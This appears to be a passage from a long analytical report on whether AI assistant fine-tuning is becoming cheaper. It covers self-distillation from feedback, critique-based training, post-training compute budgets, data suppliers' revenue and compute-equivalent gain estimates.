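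This produced comments on 81,642 answers and edits of 14,461. If each comment took five minutes (an invented figure), writing three per answer would take about 20,000 hours. Some editors ignored the comments and made the changes they thought best, so the researchers had to ask for the edits again. A model trained on the edits often copied the original answer unchanged, because human edits leave most of the text alone and copying therefore gives a low training loss. The researchers used 3,274 pairs of good and bad edits to teach the model to avoid both problems.

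Wang and colleagues trained one model to write comments on answers and another to edit them. An ordinary assistant drafts several answers, the commenting model comments on them, and the editing model revises them. A system built this way with 70-billion-parameter Llama models scored 92.7% on Arena-Hard, compared with 92.3% for DeepSeek R1 and 90.4% for OpenAI's o1-preview. With 500 prompts, the 95% interval around 92.7% is about 2.3 points either way, so these scores are very close.

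The result shows that human comments can help produce good chat answers, at least according to an automatic judge. It is weaker evidence of how efficiently an assistant learns from them, because the assistant that writes the drafts does not learn from the comments. Every question also requires extra computation for more drafts, comments and edits. The reported comparison is with other companies' models, so it cannot show what the same annotators would have achieved by comparing answers.

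### Self-distillation from feedback

A model can often correct its answer when it sees criticism, but users want a good answer the first time. Self-distillation trains the model to answer without the criticism as it would have answered with it. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced a method called self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which works as follows:

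1. The model answers a prompt $x$.
2. A program, a person or another model supplies feedback $f$ on the answer.
3. The same model processes its original answer again, this time with the feedback in its prompt, and calculates how probable each token now is. It does not write a new answer.
4. Training moves the model's predictions without the feedback towards its predictions with the feedback.

The training signal for a possible next token $v$ at position $t$ is

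$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

This is the reward from on-policy distillation, except that the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt.

In one example, the model must write a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$, and it correctly ends the range at `n + 1`. The feedback is "Don't include n." Given this feedback, the model gives a lower probability to the few tokens that set the end of the range and leaves most of the others almost unchanged, whereas a single low score would have affected the whole function.

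The main experiment used programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with error messages and failed tests from programs as feedback. If another of the model's attempts at the same problem had succeeded, the feedback also included that solution. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 27.9% to 41.2% with GRPO, which used only the pass-or-fail result, and to 48.8% with SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers.

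SDPO reduces compute slightly less than it reduces the number of answers, because it processes each answer a second time. If generation takes $2N$ FLOP per token and training takes $6N$, GRPO uses $8N$ per token and SDPO uses $10N$. A fourfold reduction in answers is therefore about a 3.2-fold reduction in FLOP, ignoring the longer prompts.

The researchers also varied the feedback and compared accuracy after 60 training steps. Error messages alone gave 39.9%, the model's own successful solutions alone gave 42.6%, and both together gave 48.3%. So most of the advantage depended on having both a worked solution and a description of the error. In another test, they averaged SDPO's signal over each answer, so that every token in an answer received the same reward, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, which suggests that the feedback helps even when it doesn't locate the error, but the full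 token-by-token signal did better.

For tasks that marked answers only as right or wrong, without error messages, Hübotter and colleagues used the model's successful attempts as feedback on its failures. SDPO averaged 70.2% across science questions and tool use for two models, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. SDPO did not lead on every task. On biology, for example, GRPO was ahead with both models after five hours.

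None of this training was on chat, but the researchers tested the code-trained models on a newer version of Arena-Hard to see whether they had lost other abilities. Chat quality fell with both methods, though slightly less with SDPO than with GRPO. Scores on the hard prompts dropped from 14.0 to 12.3 with SDPO and 12.0 with GRPO, and creative-writing scores dropped by a similar amount.

### Criticism from a larger model

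Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) used feedback closer to ordinary criticism in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered a prompt, received a critique from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, and wrote a second answer. Training then made Llama more likely to give the good second answers when it saw only the original prompt.

Song and colleagues found that GRPO wastes useful examples here because it compares each answer's reward with the group average. Suppose two of eight first answers are right, and after criticism all eight second answers are right. Every second answer then has the average reward of its group, so the learner gains nothing from it, although it still fails three-quarters of the time without criticism. The researchers instead subtract the average reward of the first answers, so each second answer gets $1 - 0.25 =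 0.75$.

The other method, feedback modelling, trains the learner to predict the critique of its answer, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. Predicting the critique gives the learner a detailed signal even when every answer is wrong. The table shows scores for first answers, with no critique during the test.

| Task | Before training | GRPO, one answer | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
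|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| MATH500, trained on the DAPO problems | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench, story writing (1–10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench, varied writing (1–10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains are very large on the puzzles and small on the maths. The writing tasks are the most similar to chat, but an AI judge scored them. Of the two writing benchmarks, WritingBench is more relevant to a general assistant because it includes kinds of writing that the training did not cover. Self-distillation scored about 0.8 points higher than GRPO on it.

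To test whether the wording of the critiques mattered, the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse on both the puzzles and the maths. But the full critiques came from a far more capable model, which could supply parts of a solution as well as point out mistakes. The experiment therefore combines the benefit of criticism with that of distillation from a stronger model. A person's comments might be less complete, or might identify problems that the stronger model misses.

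### Where self-distillation fails

Self-distillation works only if the model makes good use of the feedback. Hübotter and colleagues found that its advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and that it did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the older Qwen2.5 family.

Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, identified a further problem with SDPO. The teacher shares the student's weights and also sees the feedback, but nothing trains it to interpret feedback better. As the student improves, seeing the feedback changes the model's predictions less, and the teacher becomes worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their method adds a step that trains the teacher to make this distinction, using answers the student has already written.

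On LiveCodeBench, with feedback from programs, the new method reached 49.6%, compared with 47.3% for SDPO and 45.6% for GRPO. SDPO led GRPO by only 1.7 points in this comparison, down from 7.6 in the original SDPO paper, which used the same benchmark and base model. The lead shrank mostly because GRPO scored higher this time, so part of the original gain may have depended on how well the researchers had tuned GRPO.

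Li, Nijkamp and colleagues also report that SDPO's performance collapsed on hard maths problems and when training started from a base model that had never learned to follow instructions. Their version delayed the collapse but still ended up performing worse than GRPO. Its extra step added 30% to 55% to SDPO's running time.

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*. They prove that moving a student towards a better teacher can make the student worse. The example below follows their argument, using invented probabilities. The model can give three answers, and the training step reduces the KL divergence from student to teacher, as in SDPO's basic form.

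| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | Student after a small step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 5% | 55% | 8% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 70% | 1% | 58% |
| Bad | 0 | 25% | 44% | 34% |
| Average reward | | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.37 |

The teacher almost never gives the mediocre answer, so the step mainly takes probability away from it. Most of that probability goes to the bad answer because the student already gave that answer more often than the excellent one. In this example the student would eventually reach 0.56 if it kept moving towards the same teacher, but in real training the teacher keeps changing, so the student might not get there.

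Agrawal and colleagues propose training on what the teacher would say, by minimising $-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_T}[\log \pi(y \mid x)]$, where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. In the three-answer setting, a small step of size $\eta$ raises the average reward by about $\eta$ times the teacher's lead, so a better teacher always helps. They also show that SDPO's calculation leaves out how an early token affects later mistakes, and their method passes some of the later signal back. It outperformed SDPO on science, coding and hard maths problems, using feedback ranging from correctness marks and program output to full solutions. The experiments did not cover chat. The method can also learn from samples alone, so a human expert could in principle be the teacher.

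Das, Bhattacharya and Verma (2026), in *Function-Space Temporal Self-Distillation for Policy Optimization*, addressed the changing teacher by storing some of its earlier predictions as fixed targets. With Qwen3-8B, their method averaged 76.2% on science and tool use, compared with 72.0% for SDPO, whose results they took from the original SDPO paper. Some of the gain could come from verified reference solutions, which their method also trains on and SDPO did not use in those tests. The feedback came from answer keys and the model's own successes, with no human criticism.

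### Users' replies as feedback

Users already give chat assistants unpaid written feedback on real tasks when they reply "that's not what I asked" or "make it shorter". *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a method that learns from such replies and from a user's earlier conversations. It reports clear improvements over strong baselines when quality is measured for individual users, and benefits from the replies on both reasoning and other tasks. The paper predicts larger gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from new conversations, but its experiments used a fixed set of past ones.

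Few user replies contain useful feedback. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on real conversations, started with 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a large public collection of chats. A language model classified about 82% as neutral and 17% as negative, leaving about 1% positive. Most of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

A million follow-up messages would still contain about 170,000 complaints, without taking any annotator time, but the complaints are hard to interpret. Users sometimes complain when the assistant has correctly refused a request, and training on those complaints would teach it to comply. A user who moves on without complaining may have been satisfied or may have given up. Users who leave after a bad answer do not appear in the data. These errors are systematic, so collecting more conversations will not remove them.

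An assistant that learns from a user's replies may become better for that user without becoming better for everyone. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't show that the assistant can reach a given level of general quality with less human input.

### How much evidence concerns people and chat

The claim that richer feedback teaches more needs evidence from studies that use human feedback, train chat assistants, and test richer feedback against comparisons between responses. The table shows which of these criteria each study meets.

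| Study | Source of the feedback | Task | Chat? | Tested against human comparisons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, toxicity | A classifier | Continuing web text | No | No |
| Wu and colleagues, marked passages | People | Answers from supplied passages | No | Yes, at about equal time |
| Scheurer and colleagues, 2022 | People (the researchers) | Summaries | No | No |
| Scheurer and colleagues, 2023 | People | Summaries | No | Yes, on equal numbers of posts |
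| Wang and colleagues | People | General requests | Yes | No |
| Hübotter and colleagues | Programs and the model's own successes | Code, science, tool use | No | No |
| Song and colleagues | A larger model | Puzzles, maths, writing | Writing only, in part | No |
| Li, Nijkamp and colleagues | Programs and the model itself | Code, science, maths | No | No |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Programs and known solutions | Code, science, maths | No | No |
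| Das and colleagues | Known solutions and the model's own successes | Science, tool use | No | No |
| *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* | Users | Conversations | Yes | Not at equal annotator time |

No study in the table meets all three conditions. The two that compare rich human feedback with human comparisons are both from 2023, and neither shows a clear overall advantage for written or marked feedback. The large gains from 2026 come from feedback given by programs and models, mostly on tasks with answers that a program can check. Feedback on those tasks is quick to produce and usually right. A person's comment on a chat answer takes minutes to write, and another person might disagree with it.

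One older study, *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022), compared several kinds of human feedback on open-ended conversations with a chatbot that searches the internet. When the chatbot gave a poor answer, its human partner could respond during the conversation by marking the answer as unsatisfactory, explaining the problem in free text, or choosing a cause from a list and then supplying a better search query, the relevant search result or a better answer. Partners could not choose between two answers, so the study does not show whether criticism is worth more than comparisons.

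### The missing experiment

A direct test would give two groups of annotators the same number of paid hours. One group would compare answers and the other would criticise them, using the same chat prompts and answers from the same starting model. Random assignment would keep the more skilled writers from all ending up in the criticism group. The hours should include reading, fact-checking and any work the researchers later discard.

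With 1,000 hours each, one group could make 60,000 comparisons at a minute apiece, and another could write 12,000 critiques at five minutes apiece. For critiques to be as useful per hour, a model would have to learn as much from each one as from five comparisons. Researchers should train on a quarter, half and all of each set. If 250 hours of criticism gave the same quality as 1,000 hours of comparisons, criticism would be four times as efficient per hour.

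Critiques and comparisons should each be tested with a strong training method. Critiques could guide revisions or self-distillation. Comparisons should be tested with an online method that chooses informative pairs, since Asghari and colleagues report a tenfold saving from such a method with simulated judges. If critiques beat only comparisons collected in advance, a developer might still do better by collecting comparisons more carefully. The models being compared should also generate the same number of answers at test time, to avoid the imbalance in the 2023 summary experiment.

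Training two more models would show what the annotators contributed. One would learn from revisions that the starting model made without criticism, and the other from criticism written by a language model. If either performed as well as the model trained on human criticism, the annotators would not be the source of the gain. A third group of annotators could split its time between comparisons and criticism, because using both produced the best summaries in 2023.

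Different people should judge the finished assistants without knowing which is which, and a separate test should measure accuracy. The researchers would need about 2,200 independent votes to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 53%, the rate Wu and colleagues observed, compared with the 200 votes in that study. At the $16.50 an hour that Wu and colleagues paid, 1,000 hours for each of the three groups would cost about $50,000, before evaluation and computing.

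## Comparing efficiency gains with total spending

Using real annotators to test written criticism against comparisons would cost about $50,000. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train and test AI models, had gross sales of $250 million in one month of 2026, according to a post by its chief executive quoted in NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. This market can grow as fast as it has even if fine-tuning needs less human work than it used to, because an efficiency gain is a reduction in the cost of reaching a fixed quality level. A developer's total spending also depends on the quality it aims for, what it pays for an hour of work, and how many models it trains.

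### Price, quantity and quality

For human input, these factors multiply:

$$S = p \times \frac{h(q)}{G} \times m$$

$S$ is spending, $p$ the price of an hour, $h(q)$ the hours the old method needs to reach quality $q$, $G$ the efficiency gain and $m$ the number of models. In an invented example, a new method is four times as efficient as the old one, and reaching quality level B takes eight times as many hours as reaching the lower level A with either method.

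| Change | Hours per model | Price per hour | Models | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method, level A | 10,000 | $20 | 1 | $200,000 |
| New method, still level A | 2,500 | $20 | 1 | $50,000 |
| Aim for level B | 20,000 | $20 | 1 | $400,000 |
| Hire experts | 20,000 | $60 | 1 | $1,200,000 |
| Train a second model | 20,000 | $60 | 2 | $2,400,000 |

Spending rises 12-fold even though the method is four times as efficient. With the old method, the same two models would have cost $9.6 million. But nobody could work out the efficiency gain from the bill alone, because the bill would also be $2.4 million if the method had not improved and level B took only twice as many hours as level A.

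Price and quality are hard to separate in actual spending records. A developer may hire experts because ordinary annotators cannot judge answers at level B, so part of the higher hourly rate is the cost of aiming for higher quality.

Cheaper training can also lead developers to do more of it, which economists call a rebound effect. If the price of fine-tuning a model falls from $100,000 to $25,000, a company that used to train one model a year might train six and spend $150,000. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) claims that companies can now post-train an open model with "a fraction of the resources required at the frontier". He gives no figures, and he runs Mercor, which sells this service. He also says that Mercor's customer count more than doubled in a year to over 100, and that its growth has accelerated as companies begin training their own models.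 Some of that growth is probably a rebound effect, but only a little of it up to mid-2026, when about 91% of Mercor's revenue still came from makers of foundation models.

### Disclosed compute budgets

Few developers publish what post-training cost them, and those who do count different things. The Chinese company DeepSeek has reported the most useful figures because they cover several related models.

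| Model | Release | Reported post-training | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 65 petaflop/s-days | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 5,000 GPU-hours | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 147,000 GPU-hours | 5.5% of V3's |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | No total | Over 10%, by cost |
| OLMo 3.1 Think 32B | December 2025 | About 113,000 GPU-hours to extend one run | – |
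| *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) | October 2026 | About 18,000 GPU-hours | 51% of continued pretraining only |

Post-training DeepSeek-V3 took 5,000 GPU-hours, which cost about $10,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. If the Nvidia H800 chips ran at 20–40% of their 16-bit peak, they performed between $3.6 \times 10^{21}$ and $7.1 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. InstructGPT's two fine-tuning runs took $5.6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. So DeepSeek made a far better assistant with roughly the same amount of fine-tuning compute, although much of the improvement came from its base model. The 5,000 hours also exclude the training of an early version of R1 that generated reasoning examples for V3.

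R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of steps before answering. Of its 147,000 hours, 101,000 went to R1-Zero, an experimental version that DeepSeek trained only on tasks with checkable answers. That run used 20 times as many hours as all of V3's post-training. The growth from V3 to R1 is therefore almost no guide to the cost of teaching a model to chat. For V3.2, DeepSeek combined reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in one reinforcement-learning stage, so even a complete total would not show what the chat part cost.

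The Allen Institute for AI added a stage of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks to Tülu 3 in 2024. For OLMo 3.1, it continued an earlier reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. The prompts included chat and instruction-following as well as maths and code, so this computing time was also spent on a mixture of tasks.

The Indian model does not follow the trend towards more reinforcement learning. Its developers recorded about 17,205 GPU-hours of supervised fine-tuning and only 763 of reinforcement learning. The 51% in the table looks very high because they started from an existing model and counted only the further pretraining they did themselves. They also left out tests, discarded runs, retries and ablations. The *CantoneseLLM v2* team devoted more of its budget to reinforcement learning than to supervised fine-tuning. Small developers' budgets vary too much to show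 a trend for the whole field.

### From a hundredth of pretraining to a large share

The leading American companies publish even less, so outsiders have to estimate their budgets. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made it worthwhile to use far more compute in post-training.

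At first, increasing post-training added little to total compute. If pretraining takes 100 units of compute and post-training takes 1, tripling post-training raises the total by only 2%. Once post-training also takes 100 units, tripling it doubles the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, but expected such growth to last little more than a year. At that pace, post-training that started at a hundredth of pretraining would catch up in eight months. DeepSeek reported that its post-training was just over a tenth of pretraining 15 months after September 2024, so at least one major developer was increasing it much more slowly.

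More recently, Huxiu's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026), an article about the data supplier Handshake, says that the top teams now use as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, but gives no source. The claim is plausible for models trained heavily on agent tasks, but a forecaster should not treat it as a measurement.

GPT-5 is the clearest case of a cheaper final run alongside higher total spending. Epoch AI illustrates this with GPT-4.5, which might have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give similar overall performance after only $20 million of pretraining, so the final run would cost $22 million instead of $202 million. Yet OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. These are rough estimates, partly based on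 press reports of OpenAI's projections. Post-training made the saving possible, but the saving is in pretraining rather than in fine-tuning itself.

### Most research compute goes elsewhere

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the cost of released models' final training runs with their developers' total spending on research compute. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their spending when they went public. For the final runs, Denain and Wu estimated each model's training FLOP and converted it into dollars using a range of values for chip utilisation and rental prices.

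| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data and models they never released. The share of MiniMax's spending that went to final runs is uncertain because about 40% of its final-run spending was on one video model, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, the share falls to about 12%.

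Efficiency gains in assistant fine-tuning would barely show in OpenAI's total spending on research compute. Its final training runs in 2024 cost about $480 million. If post-training took a hundredth of that, it cost about $5 million, or 0.1% of the $5 billion the company spent on research compute that year. Making post-training ten times as efficient would have saved about $4 million. The experiments behind the fine-tuning recipe may have cost much more than the final fine-tuning run, but nobody outside the company knows how much they cost.

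Developers also spend more per FLOP when they move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, because generating answers leaves much of each chip idle. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, they give 5–20% in one place and 1–10% in another. At $2 per GPU-hour, $10^{22}$ FLOP on an H800 costs about $22,000 at 25% utilisation and $112,000 at 5%.

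### What the data suppliers earn

Human data used to be a modest expense. Meta reported using about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. In 2024, Interconnects estimated from Llama 2's numbers and industry rumours that Meta had probably spent at least $10–20 million on preference data for a final model. Llama 3.1 went through six rounds of preference training, one more than Llama 2, but Meta was already replacing much of the human-written instruction data with model output.

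The suppliers' revenue has since grown enormously. Most of them quote annualised revenue, which is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, without subtracting what they pay the people who do the work. Mercor's figures for the first half of 2026 come from financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Executives' claims or unnamed sources are the basis for several other figures, including those in ZDNet Korea's *AI가 일자리 뺏는다더니…의사·변호사 몸값 더 뛰었다, 왜?*, Inc. Russia and Kene-Okafor's *Micro1, a Scale AI competitor, touts crossing $100M ARR* (2025). Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) cites Forbes for Surge AI's revenue.

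| Supplier | Period | Reported revenue | Includes contractors' pay? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | 2024 | About $1.2 billion | Not stated | Forbes, cited by Z Finance |
| Mercor | 2025 | About $361 million | Yes | Calculated from The Information's growth figure |
| micro1 | January to December 2025 | $7 million to over $100 million, annualised | Not stated | Chief executive, in Kene-Okafor |
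| Handshake | January to April 2026 | $550 million to nearly $1 billion, annualised | Yes | No named source, in ZDNet Korea |
| Mercor | First half of 2026 | $614 million | Yes | Financial documents, in The Information |
| micro1 | Mid-2026 | $500 million, annualised | Yes; $150–200 million without it | Unnamed source, in Inc. Russia |
| Handshake | August 2026 | About $1 billion | Yes; about $300 million without it | Chief executive, in Huxiu |
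| Mercor | November 2026 | $3 billion, annualised | Yes | Chief executive, in NDTV |

Adding these figures together would mix annual sales with monthly sales scaled up to a year. Gross revenue is more useful than net revenue for measuring human work because it includes contractors' pay. Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. Inc. Russia says that micro1 keeps 60–70% of its revenue, but the net revenue it reports for the company implies 30–40%, close to what the other suppliers keep.

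Hourly pay also has to be separated from the number of hours worked. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports that Mercor says it pays an average of $111 an hour. Mercor advertises $110–250 for doctors and $60–150 for lawyers. The average AI trainer earns $31, and simple tasks pay $12–25. Some workers who label data in Swedish report earning as little as €3.

At $111 an hour, two-thirds of Mercor's $614 million would pay for about 3.7 million hours of work in six months. Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons would take about 24,000 hours at one minute each, or 118,000 hours at five minutes each. If these averages are roughly right, Mercor alone sold at least 30 times as much labour in half a year as those comparisons required.

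It is unclear how much of Mercor's growth came from higher pay. Its monthly revenue in the first half of 2026 was 3.4 times its 2025 average. If contractors' hourly pay and share of revenue stayed the same, their hours also grew 3.4-fold, but if their pay doubled, their hours grew only 1.7-fold. Dagens PS reports that Foody told Fast Company demand was three to four times what Mercor could supply, so a rise in pay would not be surprising.

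### From comparisons to expert tasks

Developers are also buying a different kind of work. Mercor's experts write medical cases, legal questions and maths problems that current models get wrong, then correct the models' answers. Writing such problems gets harder as models improve. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for Surge, describes writing problems he is certain no model will solve for two years, then watching the latest ChatGPT solve them in half an hour. Problems that models can already solve are of little use for training, so each useful problem takes more expert time than before.

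Other suppliers build environments in which a model can practise a whole job. For oil and gas work, Handshake finds people who have done the job, then recreates their files and software and writes tasks with scoring rules. Mercor bought Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. Another supplier licenses company data and builds simulated workplaces, according to Shao (2026) in *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue*.

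In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that a human comparison cost $0.67. According to press reports cited by Z Finance, one record of real user behaviour now sells in China for 1,000–3,000 yuan (about $150–440), and a complex task completed across several tools can sell for about 10,000 yuan (almost $1,500). These items contain far more than a comparison, so their higher prices don't show that comparisons became more expensive.

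Some of the money doesn't buy new human work. Constantin (2026), in *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*, reports that micro1 will spend $1 billion in 12 months on company data, twice its annualised revenue in mid-2026. Employees had presumably produced most of those records in their ordinary jobs. micro1 also sells machine-made descriptions of videos and can sell the same dataset to several customers.

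Z Finance describes an order in China for 100,000 legal, medical and programming questions and answers at 50 yuan each. After several layers of subcontracting, students received 1.5–3 yuan per item, or 3–6% of the price. The subcontractors carefully prepared the first 5% for the buyer to inspect and used scripts to fill in the rest. These details come from press reports and unnamed insiders and may not be typical, but they show that spending on data can be a very poor measure of the human work involved.

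### Why the spending fits two explanations

A sceptic could argue that fine-tuning is not getting cheaper. Developers have a strong incentive to cut costs, and they know about AI feedback, distillation and careful selection of comparisons. If those methods worked as well in practice as in papers, developers should need fewer people. Many of the published gains do depend on small models, simulated judges or a teacher model that someone else paid to train.

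The opposite argument is that developers have put the savings from cheaper fine-tuning into harder goals. They can now get a pleasant, well-organised assistant for much less than in 2022, so they pay for expert work and task environments instead. This explanation better fits the kinds of work on sale. Suppliers have moved into simulated offices and oil-industry software, and a continued need for as much human work to build an assistant of 2022 quality would not explain that move.

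However, "reinvested" is misleading if it suggests that the savings paid for the growth. If ten developers had each spent $20 million a year on comparisons and then stopped entirely, they would free $200 million a year, less than Mercor's gross sales in its best month. In the GPT-5 illustration, the $180 million saved on the final run is also small compared with the $4 billion rise in research compute. Most of the money must be new, and developers probably spend it because post-training now improves the capabilities they can sell more than it used to. They might have spent much of it even if assistant fine-tuning had not become cheaper.

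Four kinds of data would help separate these explanations:

1. **The current cost of an old quality level.** A developer could train a model to match a saved 2023 assistant in preference and accuracy, then report the FLOP and the hours of human work. If fine-tuning has not become cheaper, the cost should be close to the original.
2. **Post-training compute by purpose.** Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, recommends reporting total FLOP together with how much goes to generating answers, updating the model and scoring answers. Developers would also need to separate chat from checkable tasks.
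3. **Suppliers' hours and pay by type of work.** Falling hours for chat comparisons alongside rising hours for expert tasks would support the reinvestment argument, but only if the finished assistants were no worse at chat.
4. **The number of models and failed runs.** Without it, a developer that trains ten times as many models looks the same as one whose models each cost ten times as much.

The first would settle the question for compute and human work, even if companies kept the rest of their accounts private, as long as the old and new recipes started from the same base model.

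## Estimating a yearly rate and making a forecast

Estimating a yearly rate requires the same measurement on recipes from different years. The experiments on LoRA, DPO, distillation and online RLHF can't be used to estimate one, because each compares methods that the researchers ran side by side, at whatever quality level suited the paper. The closest things to a published rate are compute-equivalent gain, which expresses how much a technique helps, and an informal estimate from the AI company Anthropic, but neither is a yearly series for assistant fine-tuning.

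### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to compare techniques that improve a model after pretraining, from web browsing to fine-tuning. Papers on these techniques use different benchmarks, so the researchers converted each improvement into training compute:

1. Measure the performance $p$ of a model trained with compute $C$, without the technique.
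2. Measure the performance $p^*$ of a model trained with the same compute, with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute $C'$ that a model without the technique would need to reach $p^*$.

The compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$, so a technique that helps as much as five times more training compute has a gain of 5. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so most of their figures are lower bounds from other papers. For example, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on three language benchmarks. OpenAI had trained both sizes on the same number of tokens, so the gain is over 130 (175/1.3).

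| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning compute, as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, on following instructions | Over 3,900 | 0.31% |
| InstructGPT, on three language benchmarks | Over 130 | 0.31% |
| WebGPT: eight times as many human examples of web browsing | About 13 | 0.01% |
| Orca: training on explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | About 10 | 2.5% |
| Human marks on each step of a maths solution | About 8 | 0.001% |

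The largest figure, 3,900, is the least reliable. Supervised fine-tuning improved the win rate more than a 30-fold increase in model size did, and RLHF then improved it further, by more than a 130-fold increase did. Multiplying 30 by 130 gives 3,900, but a footnote in the paper multiplies 4 by 130 and gets 520. Davidson and colleagues call the result overly optimistic because RLHF trains for human preference, which is what the win rate measures. InstructGPT showed no gain on many other language benchmarks.

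The Orca figure depends on a guess about OpenAI's compute. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT, which the researchers think took between 4 and 24 times as much compute to train, so they used the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 10. The last row depends on a line through two points, with the score rising from 52% to 72% when compute increased 200 times. Marking each step raised the score by 8 points, which on that line is equivalent to using $200^{8/20}$, or about 8, times as much compute.

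People labelled 800,000 steps for that last result. At five seconds per step, that is about 1,100 hours of work, which compute-equivalent gain doesn't count. The problem is clearer in the WebGPT row, where the "technique" is simply more human data. Compute-equivalent gain measures how much pretraining a technique replaces, while the efficiency gain $G$ measures how much less fine-tuning is needed to reach a given quality. A developer could raise compute-equivalent gain every year by spending more on fine-tuning, without improving $G$.

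The cost column is also too low for RLHF. Davidson and colleagues divided the tokens in InstructGPT's reinforcement-learning run by the tokens in pretraining, which gives 0.17%. But the token count covers only part of PPO's computation, and OpenAI's own compute figures give 1.6%, nearly ten times as much.

Some gains are huge only because the baseline barely improves with scale. For a model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned mathematical text, a fitted line gives a gain of 1,700 on a hard maths benchmark. Adding majority voting, in which the model submits its most common answer, raises that to 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausible. They also warn that researchers tend to choose benchmarks that favour their methods, and that each gain applies at one model size.

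The paper includes one pair of successive methods, both for checking maths solutions. A 2021 method trained a checking model only on whether final answers were correct, and a later method improved on it by using human marks on each step. An eightfold gain in about two years is 2.8x a year. This rate comes from a single pair, though, and Davidson and colleagues leave measuring the rate of improvement over time to future research.

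### The source of the threefold estimate

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training enhancements currently improve efficiency a further threefold each year. The paper multiplies this by the yearly growth in training compute (4.5x) and in the efficiency of pretraining algorithms (3x). On this basis, the best models improve as if physical training compute were growing more than 30-fold a year.

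Their reference leads to page 16 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic wanted to define a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, so it needed a figure for normal progress. A footnote gives one:

$$4.2 \times 2.8 \times 3 \approx 35 \text{ times a year}$$

The three factors are growth in training compute, better algorithms, and post-training enhancements. Anthropic links to a published source for each of the first two. It labels the third only as an "informal estimate" and gives no data, method or list of techniques.

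Elsewhere in the same policy, Anthropic schedules some safety tests every six months because it does not yet have a metric for the effect of "finetuning and other capability elicitation methods". These methods also include better prompting and agent scaffolding, which is software that lets a model work through a task in steps. Progress in prompting and scaffolding could produce a threefold gain even if assistant fine-tuning had not improved.

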